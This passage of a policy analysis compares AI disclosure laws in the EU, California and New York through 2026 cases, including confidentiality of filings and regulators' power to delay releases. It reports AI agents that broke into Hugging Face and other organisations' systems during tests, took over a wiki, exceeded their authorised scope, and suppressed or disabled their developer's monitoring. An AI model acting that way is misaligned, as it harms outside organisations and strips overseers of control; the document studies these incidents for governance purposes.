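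A better rule would keep the compute trigger for the first notice and require a second filing when a company finishes a serious assessment of a model or starts relying on it internally, regardless of the model's compute. The Commission would still hear about the large model in the example by 15 July 2026. If the second filing were due two weeks after the assessment, New York would hear about the model's risks by 16 January 2027 instead of 30 April. The company would also have to file for the distilled model once its engineers began to rely on it.

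## What the notices showed and missed in 2026

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force in 2026, so the year's cases are evidence only about the EU and California laws. They show more about the public documents than the confidential ones, because neither the Commission nor Cal OES appears to have published what it received before any release. Officials may therefore have known more than the public did.

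### GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's own framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Goldman (2026) reported that day, in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, that the model outperformed rival systems on coding tests but raised new cybersecurity risks. OpenAI treated it as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's public document on how it handles severe risks.

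Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release. If that is right, OpenAI failed to follow its own framework, which SB 53 forbids.

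OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the point in the safety report it published with the model. According to Fortune, OpenAI wrote there that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone for a long time.

The Attorney General does not appear to have brought a case over the allegation, and it is unclear whether his office examined it. If he had brought one, a court would have had to interpret an ambiguous sentence that OpenAI had publicly explained on release day. SB 53's good-faith exception would not have helped OpenAI, because it protects statements, not failures to follow a framework. But OpenAI could have argued that the safety report was a permitted change to the framework.

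The episode is still the best evidence that SB 53's public documents can be useful. A small group compared the framework with the release documents in less than a week and found a specific question for OpenAI to answer, which it could do only because both were public.

It is hard to know whether other companies' documents have similar problems, because no published study appears to have scored the large developers' frameworks and transparency reports against SB 53. A reader could easily do much of this work by checking each framework for the ten required subjects and each report for the four required summaries. That would identify missing items, but not assessments that a company did badly or summaries that it never sent to Cal OES.

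### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted it to 12 American technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and 40 organisations it did not name. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model before the launch.

European officials had seen much less. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that, of eight national cybersecurity agencies whose officials Politico interviewed, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos. The BSI had been in contact with Anthropic for some weeks before the announcement, according to Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă*, but had not been able to test the model.

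It is less clear what the AI Office knew. It had a regular dialogue with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but did not answer when journalists asked whether that dialogue covered Mythos. Anthropic probably had to notify the Commission well before April. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the training compute for the older Claude Opus 4 is five times the EU's compute threshold, so Mythos was almost certainly above it. Anthropic would not have needed to send a new notice if Mythos came from a training run it had already reported.

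The national agencies would still have been surprised even if a notice had been filed on time. The notice would have gone to the Commission, and its compute estimate would not have shown that the model was unusually good at finding software flaws.

The Code of Practice's model report would have been more useful, but a signatory must provide it only when placing the model on the EU market. Under the Act, free supply can count as placing a model on the market, so a single partner using Mythos in the EU might have been enough to trigger the duty. Whether any of the first 52 partners used it there is not public. According to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026), Anthropic extended the preview on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. This expansion made a user in the EU much more likely.

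California's rules were easier to apply. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems, which went beyond helping Anthropic evaluate it, so the restricted launch was almost certainly a deployment. Anthropic therefore had to publish a transparency report by launch day. Anthropic's staff had also used the model widely before launch. If the company assessed the risks of that use and filed a summary at the end of March, Cal OES would have received it shortly before the announcement.

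European officials then wanted access to the model itself, which a notice does not provide. In late May, Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. On 1 June the two sides were still negotiating terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to European systems, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a US export order later in June shut ENISA out, although some early testers, such as Cisco, kept the preview version.

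The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later version. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) noted that ENISA still could not use the latest version, Mythos 5.1. By then ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The AI Office has had the power to evaluate models since 2 August (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). ENISA got its access less than six weeks later, but the Commission credited "constructive engagement" for this. There is no public sign that it used the power or threatened to.

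Under voluntary cooperation, Anthropic could decide each time which governments would see a model. Britain's institute tested Mythos before the launch, though no law required it, but Bloomberg's source said that the institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems and that it had told the police, but it did not know whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its co-founder later said the company had suspected a frontier laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, DW reported. OpenAI came forward on 21 July, and later said it had discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

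On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI had briefed them about its role before announcing it publicly, and that Anthropic, which had just disclosed similar incidents, had done the same. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes them as saying they might follow up more formally. If OpenAI's account is right, the Commission cannot have had much more than a day's warning.

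Most of the agents were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had not released, according to Narayan. SB 53 therefore required no transparency report on it. OpenAI may have owed Cal OES a summary if it had assessed the model's risks, but that depends on whether testing counts as internal use, which is unsettled.

Whether the research model required an EU notice depends on OpenAI's plans for it. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* quotes OpenAI calling it an "even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that OpenAI meant to release it. If so, under the Commission's reading, OpenAI would have had to send a notice during development. If OpenAI had built it purely for research, it could have relied on the Act's exclusion for research models. The public does not know whether OpenAI sent a notice. Even if OpenAI did, the Commission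 would not have learned from a compute estimate how OpenAI was going to test the model.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance pointed out that the other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. DW reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 that month after delaying it at the US government's request. The government's attention before the release did not prevent the attack during OpenAI's internal tests.

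After the attack, the relevant duty was incident reporting. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and the Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required that report but may not require one after future incidents. An attack by unreleased models alone would be a harder case, because Article 55's duties begin when a provider places a model on the market.

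The attack does not fit well into SB 53's categories of critical safety incident. Most do not apply, because there are no reports that anyone was hurt and the known damage is far below $1 billion. The attack could qualify only if the models deceived OpenAI to undermine its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could not easily rely on the Act's exception for tests designed to provoke deceptive behaviour, because this test was meant to measure hacking ability. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report with Cal OES.

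### Incidents that outsiders found

The attack on Hugging Face turned out to be one of several incidents.

| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | What the Commission is known to have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on 30 July | A briefing before the announcement |
| OpenAI agents target RubyGems, a software registry | May 2026 | Independent researchers, in September | No formal report by 18 September |
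| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | 11 May to 2 July 2026 | Independent researchers, by early September | An incident report, by 7 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | A briefing before OpenAI's announcement, and an incident report |

The wiki had been dormant until the agents began leaving messages for one another there. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

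A Commission spokesperson confirmed two days later that OpenAI had sent an incident report, but would not say when. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident promptly or only after the researchers had exposed it. Euractiv later wrote in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The spokesperson's statement is better evidence because it came from the office that received the report and was carried by several news agencies. The two accounts would be consistent if OpenAI had filed late.

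The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had sent no formal report on RubyGems by 18 September. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry to do harmless tasks and fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. On OpenAI's account, there was no serious incident to report. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report, so a provider can take a narrow view and file nothing.

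The Code's deadlines leave a similar gap. They cover cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, but The Next Web notes that they set no clear deadline for a model that behaves in unintended ways without causing measurable harm.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Faegre Drinker. Anthropic could not have reported these incidents before the review because it did not know about them. A stricter filing deadline does not help with incidents that a company has not noticed, though a duty to monitor tests might.

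### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI did not deploy the model, so SB 53 did not require a transparency report. The Act is supposed to work this way, but it means that OpenAI had to publish less about a model it considered too risky to release than if it had released it. The public learned about the test results from the press.

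Cal OES may not have learned about the findings from OpenAI either. The internal-use summary covers risks from a company's own use of a model, while OpenAI was apparently deciding whether the model was safe for customers. If OpenAI assessed only that question, it could have left the findings out of its next summary. A careful company would also assess whether the model might exceed its authority when staff use it, but SB 53 leaves that to the company's framework.

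The Commission may also have received nothing specific about GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI built it on the same large training run as GPT-6 Astra, the Commission would treat the two as one model and an earlier notice would cover both. OpenAI has not published enough about the model's training for outsiders to tell whether it did. Officials could still have learned about the problem through the updates the Code of Practice requires.

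In early October OpenAI reported another problem with internal models. According to the Associated Press' account of California's later lawsuit, agents the company was already using had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This behaviour comes much closer to SB 53's deception category than GPT-6.1 Astra's test results do, because it happened during internal use and involved the developer's own monitoring. It is unclear whether it met all of the category's conditions, and neither OpenAI nor the state appears to have said whether the company filed a report.

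### The Commission's requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers over model providers in late August 2026, when it sent them requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date is more likely, because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had told Euractiv about the requests by 26 August (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

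According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The other asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission made both under Article 91, which lets it demand documents and information to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 sets the basic duties for all general-purpose models. No public account mentions questions about Article 52, so the requests do not show whether companies had sent their notices on time.

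Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reported that the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September but did not name the recipients. In October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, and that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays that report and quotes Virkkunen's list of subjects. The list matches the August requests on safety, so the requests Euronews described were probably the same ones.

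If Euronews is right, this is the clearest case in 2026 of an official using a legal power to go beyond what a company chose to disclose. But the AI Office's enforcement unit had only 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act's exemption for research, testing and development does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) explains that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes a contained test and affects real systems. A Commission official thinks the Act can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

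The official's view fits the Act's wording poorly, because the Act defines real-world testing as a way to gather data on how an AI system performs its intended purpose, and that does not describe an accident well. The view still has some appeal, since a test that reaches another company's servers is no longer confined to a laboratory. The Commission has a stronger argument for GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model was already on the market. For the unreleased model behind most of the agents, it would probably need a court to accept a broad reading of the Act. By mid-October, the Commission had not announced a breach or a fine.

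### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court under public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Press accounts mention no claim under SB 53.

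Bonta's choice of laws fits his allegations. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times). SB 53 does not set a standard for test environments, so Bonta could have used it against unsafe testing only if the testing broke OpenAI's own framework. His complaint that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive is closer to what SB 53 covers, but a promise to keep test sessions under strict control might not concern catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

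The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its test environments. He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, Engadget reports. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. If a court counted each time as one violation, the penalties would come to only $200,000, but the state could try to count violations another way, such as by the number of people who saw a misleading statement. Either way, the court order would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

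The suit also claims that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas with a few dozen redacted messages, some blog posts and a "smattering of publicly available information". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and no court has tested either account. It is not public whether Bonta's investigators had seen any confidential SB 53 filings from OpenAI when he sued. If they had, they evidently still had questions, because Bonta told the court that the true extent of OpenAI's violations was still unknown.

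## Who may read the filings

Outsiders cannot check what OpenAI told Cal OES in 2026, because SB 53 exempts a developer's internal-use summaries and incident reports from public records requests. The EU and New York protect similar filings. All three laws refer to trade secrets and security when they limit public access.

### What a developer might need to keep secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, and that a business takes reasonable steps to keep secret. California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive both use roughly this test. Protection lasts only while the information stays secret, and a rival that works it out independently is free to use it.

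An unreleased model's capabilities can meet the test. Suppose a laboratory finds that a new training method doubles the time its model can work without human help. A rival that learned only the result would know the improvement was possible, and could move researchers and chips towards finding it. Release ends much of this advantage because customers can then measure what the model does, though the training method may stay secret for years.

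The security risk of sharing information depends on who could misuse it, regardless of its commercial value. A statement that a model evaded monitoring in three out of a hundred trials gives an attacker little help, but a description of the prompts that achieved this would let someone else repeat it. Even a conclusion without technical details can be risky if it identifies a target. For example, a foreign intelligence service that reads that an unreleased model is exceptionally good at finding software flaws learns which developer's servers to break into.

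Security weaknesses described in a filing can stay sensitive for longer than trade secrets. A summary written in March may contain few trade secrets by September, when the model is on sale, but a weakness it describes in the company's monitoring could still affect the next model.

### The EU's confidentiality rules

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. They must protect trade secrets, source code, investigations, and public and national security. They may request only data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These rules cover both compute notices and the longer reports that companies send under the Code of Practice.

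Article 78 still allows the Commission to exchange information with national governments and issue warnings. The Commission can also share confidential information with regulators in "third countries" that have signed a confidentiality arrangement with it. It is unclear whether an arrangement with an agency of a single American state would qualify.

Trade secrets also limit the list of systemic-risk models that the European Commission must publish. Article 52, as given on the Commission's website, makes the list subject to the protection of intellectual property and confidential business information. This should make little difference for a model already on sale, since the public knows it exists. But if a provider gives notice eight months before release, listing the model would reveal the training run. The provider could reasonably ask the Commission to leave the model off the list until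 launch, so the public might not learn about upcoming models even if the Commission keeps the list up to date.

EU citizens and residents can also request a notice or report under Regulation 1049/2001, the Union's access-to-documents law. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies release. If release would undermine public security, it must refuse even if there is such an interest. If these exceptions cover only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

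A dispute about medicines suggests how courts might decide who can read the filings. PTC Therapeutics, a drug company, tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a clinical study report on a treatment for muscular dystrophy. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled for the agency because the company had not explained specifically how release would harm it. But the European Commission had already authorised that drug for sale, so a provider whose model is still in training has a stronger case for secrecy. It can also cite Article 78.

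### California's exemption and redactions

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, under which anyone can ask to see state records. The exemption, which Counsel Stack reproduces, sets no conditions. Cal OES does not have to show that release would do harm, and a journalist cannot use SB 53 to argue that the public interest outweighs the harm, as one could when requesting documents from EU institutions. The exemption has no end date, so it still applies after the model is on sale.

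Developers publish the framework and the transparency report, but may redact either where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. A developer that does so must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself, and keep the original for five years. For example, it might publish a test result with the name of a biological procedure blacked out and explain that it removed the name for public safety.

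The California Legislature did not require anyone to approve redactions and gave the public no way to appeal them. The Attorney General could demand the original text in an investigation, and it should still exist because of the five-year retention rule.

A developer can often avoid redactions because the transparency report needs to contain only summaries of the developer's risk assessments. The developer can leave an awkward detail out of a summary, which, unlike a redaction, doesn't show readers that something is missing. The ban on materially misleading statements restricts such omissions only when they make the rest of the report misleading.

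Martinez, in the American University Business Law Review, infers that a developer may not redact documents it sends only to the government, such as the internal-use summaries. That could be awkward for a company that builds its models with information licensed under non-disclosure agreements. The problem seems manageable, since the company writes the summary and can usually describe a risk without revealing a supplier's information.

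### What California's officials may pass on

Under SB 53, Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The clause does not mention internal-use summaries.

A court could infer from this list that the Legislature wanted the summaries to stay inside Cal OES. But the Act does not expressly forbid sharing them. It limits access to "personnel with a specific need to know" but does not require them to work for Cal OES. The Public Records Act also lets an agency give an exempt record to another government agency that agrees to keep it confidential, without losing the exemption. Cal OES therefore has a decent case for showing one alarming summary to a federal specialist, but a weak one for sending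 every summary to the Legislature.

California could also end up with fewer incident reports to share. Cal OES may designate a federal reporting scheme that is at least as strict as SB 53's, and a developer can then comply by following that scheme without reporting to California. New York allows the same substitution, but a developer that uses it must send DIGIT a copy of every federal report at the same time. Neither state lets a developer replace its internal-use summaries this way.

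### New York's wider sharing clause

The redaction rules in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* match California's almost word for word. The main difference is who may receive the confidential filings. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* lets DIGIT pass both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to cover Congress, a California agency and perhaps a foreign regulator. DIGIT may consider the risks to trade secrets and security before it shares a document, but it does not have to.

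New York exempts these filings from its Freedom of Information Law (FOIL), including copies that DIGIT has passed on. But FOIL applies only to New York agencies, so the exemption would not protect a copy held by a Texas agency. A copy held by a federal agency would probably be protected, because the federal records law exempts confidential commercial information. DIGIT would need to check the recipient's law each time it shared a filing.

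New York's exemption also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports on internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send them is in section 1422. California put the equivalent duty in the same section as its transparency report, and New York apparently moved it without updating the cross-reference. Someone who requested a summary could argue that the exemption does not apply, but that argument would probably fail because it would leave part of the exemption with nothing to cover. FOIL also has a general exemption for commercial information whose release would seriously harm a company's competitive position.

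| Filing | Can the public get it on request? | Who else may receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU notice or model report | Sometimes, if no exception applies | National authorities, and foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement |
| California incident report | No | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
| California internal-use summary | No | The sharing clause does not mention it |
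| New York incident report | No | Other governmental entities |
| New York internal-use summary | Almost certainly not | Other governmental entities |

New York's exemption does not mention the disclosure statement, in which a private laboratory lists its major owners. FOIL's ordinary rules would apparently apply to a request for that statement.

### When publishing a filing takes property

If a state published the summaries, a developer could claim that the state had taken its property. The US Constitution requires governments to pay for private property they take for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can count as such property.

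Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data before it could sell a pesticide. It objected to rules that let the agency publish some of the data and use it when assessing rivals' products. The Supreme Court's ruling on each set of data depended on the protections in the law when Monsanto filed it.

From October 1972 to September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and barred the agency from disclosing it. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee, so disclosing those secrets would be a taking. The law contained no such guarantee before 1972, so the Court found no taking of earlier data. After September 1978, companies had notice that the agency could disclose health and safety data. A company that filed anyway accepted this condition in return for permission to sell its product, so disclosure was not a taking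 then either.

SB 53 currently promises confidentiality, so a developer that files a summary in 2027 is in much the same position as Monsanto in the mid-1970s. If the Legislature later made those summaries public, the state might have to pay for any trade secrets it revealed. Changing the rule only for future summaries would be safer. The promise of confidentiality is harder to undo than most of California's early choices about SB 53, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

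Even a rule for future filings would carry some legal risk, because Monsanto received a registration in return for its data, while California gives a developer no equivalent permission. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the ability to sell an ordinary product, in that case raisins, as a special government benefit, and it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A developer would presumably argue that its model is also an ordinary product, and the state would reply that it is closer to a dangerous pesticide.

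Massachusetts required tobacco companies to file the ingredients of each brand and allowed officials to publish them if that could reduce risks to health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court held that the law was an unconstitutional taking. The ruling makes it risky for a state to publish trade secrets, but it does not prevent a state from requiring a confidential filing.

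### Compelled speech and the training-data law

Even if filings are kept confidential, developers can also argue that a disclosure duty forces them to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts are more lenient when a business has to state plain facts about its products than when it has to give an opinion. *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required online services to assess how they might harm children and give the assessments to the Attorney General on request. The assessments were confidential, but a federal appeals court held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional.

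A developer that has made no assessment has nothing to file under SB 53's internal-use summary requirement. This gap makes the requirement easier to defend and may help the law survive in court. The risks involved, such as a model evading its monitors, are also less connected to controversial speech than content harmful to children is. A developer might have a better chance of challenging the framework, which the Act does require it to write.

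The closest test so far involves another California law, AB 2013. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources and whether any of it is copyrighted. xAI sued just before the law took effect, arguing that it takes trade secrets and compels speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, but did not make a final decision on either argument.

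A win for xAI on trade secrets would not necessarily endanger SB 53, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, whereas AB 2013 has no general exception for them. A win on compelled speech could matter more, because SB 53 also requires developers to publish statements about their models.

### Candour and outside scrutiny

The main argument for confidentiality is that a company will write more frankly if rivals, journalists and people who might sue it cannot read its filing. A reporting system in aviation offers some support. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and other aviation workers, who have sent in well over a million. NASA removes the details that identify people and publishes many of the reports.

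However, those reports are voluntary, and the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it promptly. SB 53 offers developers no such leniency, so a company may reveal less to a government that can fine it than a pilot reveals to NASA.

Confidentiality also reduces legal risk less than a company might hope. The exemption prevents members of the public from getting the summary through a records request, but someone injured by a model can still sue the developer and demand the full assessment as evidence.

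Confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking the filing. The watchdog group that challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex relied on two public documents. If the contradiction it alleged had been between two confidential summaries, only officials could have noticed it.

If Cal OES received an alarming summary and left it unread for six months, nobody outside the office would know. This is a serious weakness because the law does not require the office to read the summaries.

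The amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described in September 2025 removed whole categories of information from public view. Some details could help a thief or a rival and should stay confidential, but much of the information could probably have been published safely.

### Public versions

A state could require two versions of each internal-use summary, a full one for officials and a shorter one for the public. The EU's Code of Practice contains a limited version of this idea. Signatories promise to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, without sensitive commercial information or details that would weaken their safeguards.

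Under American pesticide law, the public can get health and safety data, but companies can generally keep their manufacturing processes secret. The EPA may not knowingly give the data to a business that sells pesticides abroad, so people who request it must confirm that they do not represent one. A similar rule for AI could let researchers read a company's test results while keeping them from its rivals, but one careless reader could defeat it by posting them online.

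Delayed publication would be simpler. A state could require a public version of each summary six months after the model's release, without any details that still threatened security. By then, the model's capabilities would be mostly known. This would not warn anyone before release, but outsiders could compare the company's predictions with what happened and ask what officials had done with them.

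New York might be able to require publication without a new law, through DIGIT's rulemaking power under N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429. DIGIT would do better to require a separate public document than to release the confidential summary, because the Act gives developers a confidential way to file. In California, only the Legislature could create a new publication duty.

### Aggregate reports

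From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised totals for the incidents it has reviewed. New York's DIGIT begins reporting a year later and may include any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety, so it could also report on the internal-use summaries. Both offices must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

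Anonymity is hard to preserve with so few companies. If only two report incidents and the state publishes a total of seven, the company that reported three knows its rival reported four. A total covering more companies reveals less about each one, but a breakdown by type of incident could still expose a company. Statistical agencies handle this by withholding any figure based on too few businesses.

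Cal OES could avoid most of this problem by publishing figures about its own work: how many summaries it received, how many its staff read, and how often they asked a company for more information. The figures would not reveal what a particular model can do, but together they would show whether staff were reviewing the summaries.

### Vetted readers

A state could also let a few approved outsiders read the full filings. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers similar access to large online platforms' internal data if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets.

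New York's research centre at Binghamton may be able to read some filings. As part of the state university system, it probably counts as a governmental entity, so the sharing clause apparently allows DIGIT to send it internal-use summaries. Engadget reported that the centre studies only public documents. If so, that may be the state's choice rather than a limit in the Act.

Vetted readers could find technical mistakes that a small state office would miss. They are less useful for checking the office itself, because it chooses them and can stop sending them documents. They could check the office more effectively if they were allowed to publish general conclusions without its permission.

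### Narayan's plan to share filings between states

Narayan proposes that New York share confidential safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. DIGIT is well placed to try this because it is part of the state's financial regulator. He argues that the proposal needs no new legislation, and the sharing clause supports this argument because it covers summaries as well as incident reports.

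States with no frontier AI law would gain most from access, since their hospitals and water systems face the same risks but their officials receive no filings. California could also benefit, because Cal OES could compare a company's New York summary with the one it received and ask about any differences.

But a secure platform protects a document only until somebody takes a copy off it. Each recipient has its own staff and records law, so every copy adds another way for the information to leak. A developer that expects officials in fifty states to read its summary may also write a vaguer one. DIGIT could reduce these risks by sharing only with states that can guarantee confidentiality.

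New York would also share more than it got back from California, because California's sharing clause does not mention summaries and the "appropriate state agencies" that may receive its incident reports are probably California's own. New York could start by sharing reports of serious incidents, since other states would benefit most from a quick warning about those, and add the summaries once it has seen how well the recipients protect those reports.

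## Whether regulators should be able to delay a release

None of the three laws contains a waiting period. Once a developer has filed or published the required documents, it can release a model the same day.

Governments have delayed releases anyway. In 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, and in June the Trump administration used export controls to temporarily bar access to Claude Mythos. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that the same controls also led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, a model that was already widely available. Officials can evidently stop a release if they are determined enough, but no rule sets out in advance when companies should expect this, how long it will last or what would end it.

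### What the Commission can do before a launch

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models (Article 91), evaluate their models (Article 92), have a model restricted or withdrawn (Article 93), and fine providers (Article 101). These powers are much stronger than those of Cal OES or DIGIT, but they work best on a model that is already on sale.

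Withdrawal is the clearest example, since a provider cannot withdraw a model it has not yet put on the market. A restriction could in principle begin on launch day, but a provider would object that most of its duties start only when it places the model on the market, so there is no breach to correct before then.

The Commission has two ways around this. One is to fine a provider that ignores the duty to notify, which can apply months before release, while the model is still in training. But the fine would be for the missing notice, and the provider could remedy the breach by filing one, no matter how dangerous the model is.

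The Commission's other way to delay a release relies on its practice of treating everything built on one large training run as a single model. If a company sells one version and is about to release a much more capable one from the same run, the Commission can argue that the model is already on the market and that its powers therefore cover the new version. This argument would be weaker against a model from a new training run.

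The Commission may not need to settle the point. If its officials tell a company that they expect to restrict a model as soon as it goes on sale, the company will probably postpone the launch, because withdrawing a product that customers already use is expensive and embarrassing. But officials can make that threat only if they know what the model can do, and Article 52 doesn't require the company to include that information in its notice.

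### The ban that New York removed

The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 barred developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The March 2026 amendments removed this ban.

Unlike a waiting period, a ban like this does not delay the developer of a safe model, because no official has to review the model and no set period has to pass before release. A developer with a worrying test result has to decide whether the risk is unreasonable, and may delay its own release to find out. The drawback is that "unreasonable" has no fixed meaning until a court defines it, probably after a release has caused harm. A developer that wrongly believed its model was safe would still release it on the planned date.

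The ban would also have been hard to enforce before a release. The Attorney General could hardly have asked a court to stop a launch without knowing it was coming, and nothing in the Act required developers to announce launches in advance. A ban on dangerous releases and a requirement to give early notice therefore support each other, although New York's legislature considered them separately.

Developers can still write a similar ban into their own frontier AI frameworks, which both states require them to follow. But each company chooses what level of danger would stop a release, and can change that level.

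New York's retreat fits a wider pattern. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". This explains why no state can delay a release, but it is a weak argument against giving regulators that power. A rule that mirrors what companies already do will rarely make them act against their wishes.

### California's proposal for emergency orders

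California reopened the question in the autumn of 2026. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Newsom cited apparent attempts to create biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security. He asked for recommendations, which the state's Government Operations Agency published in November as "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond". Four outside experts advised on the paper, and the agency consulted the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

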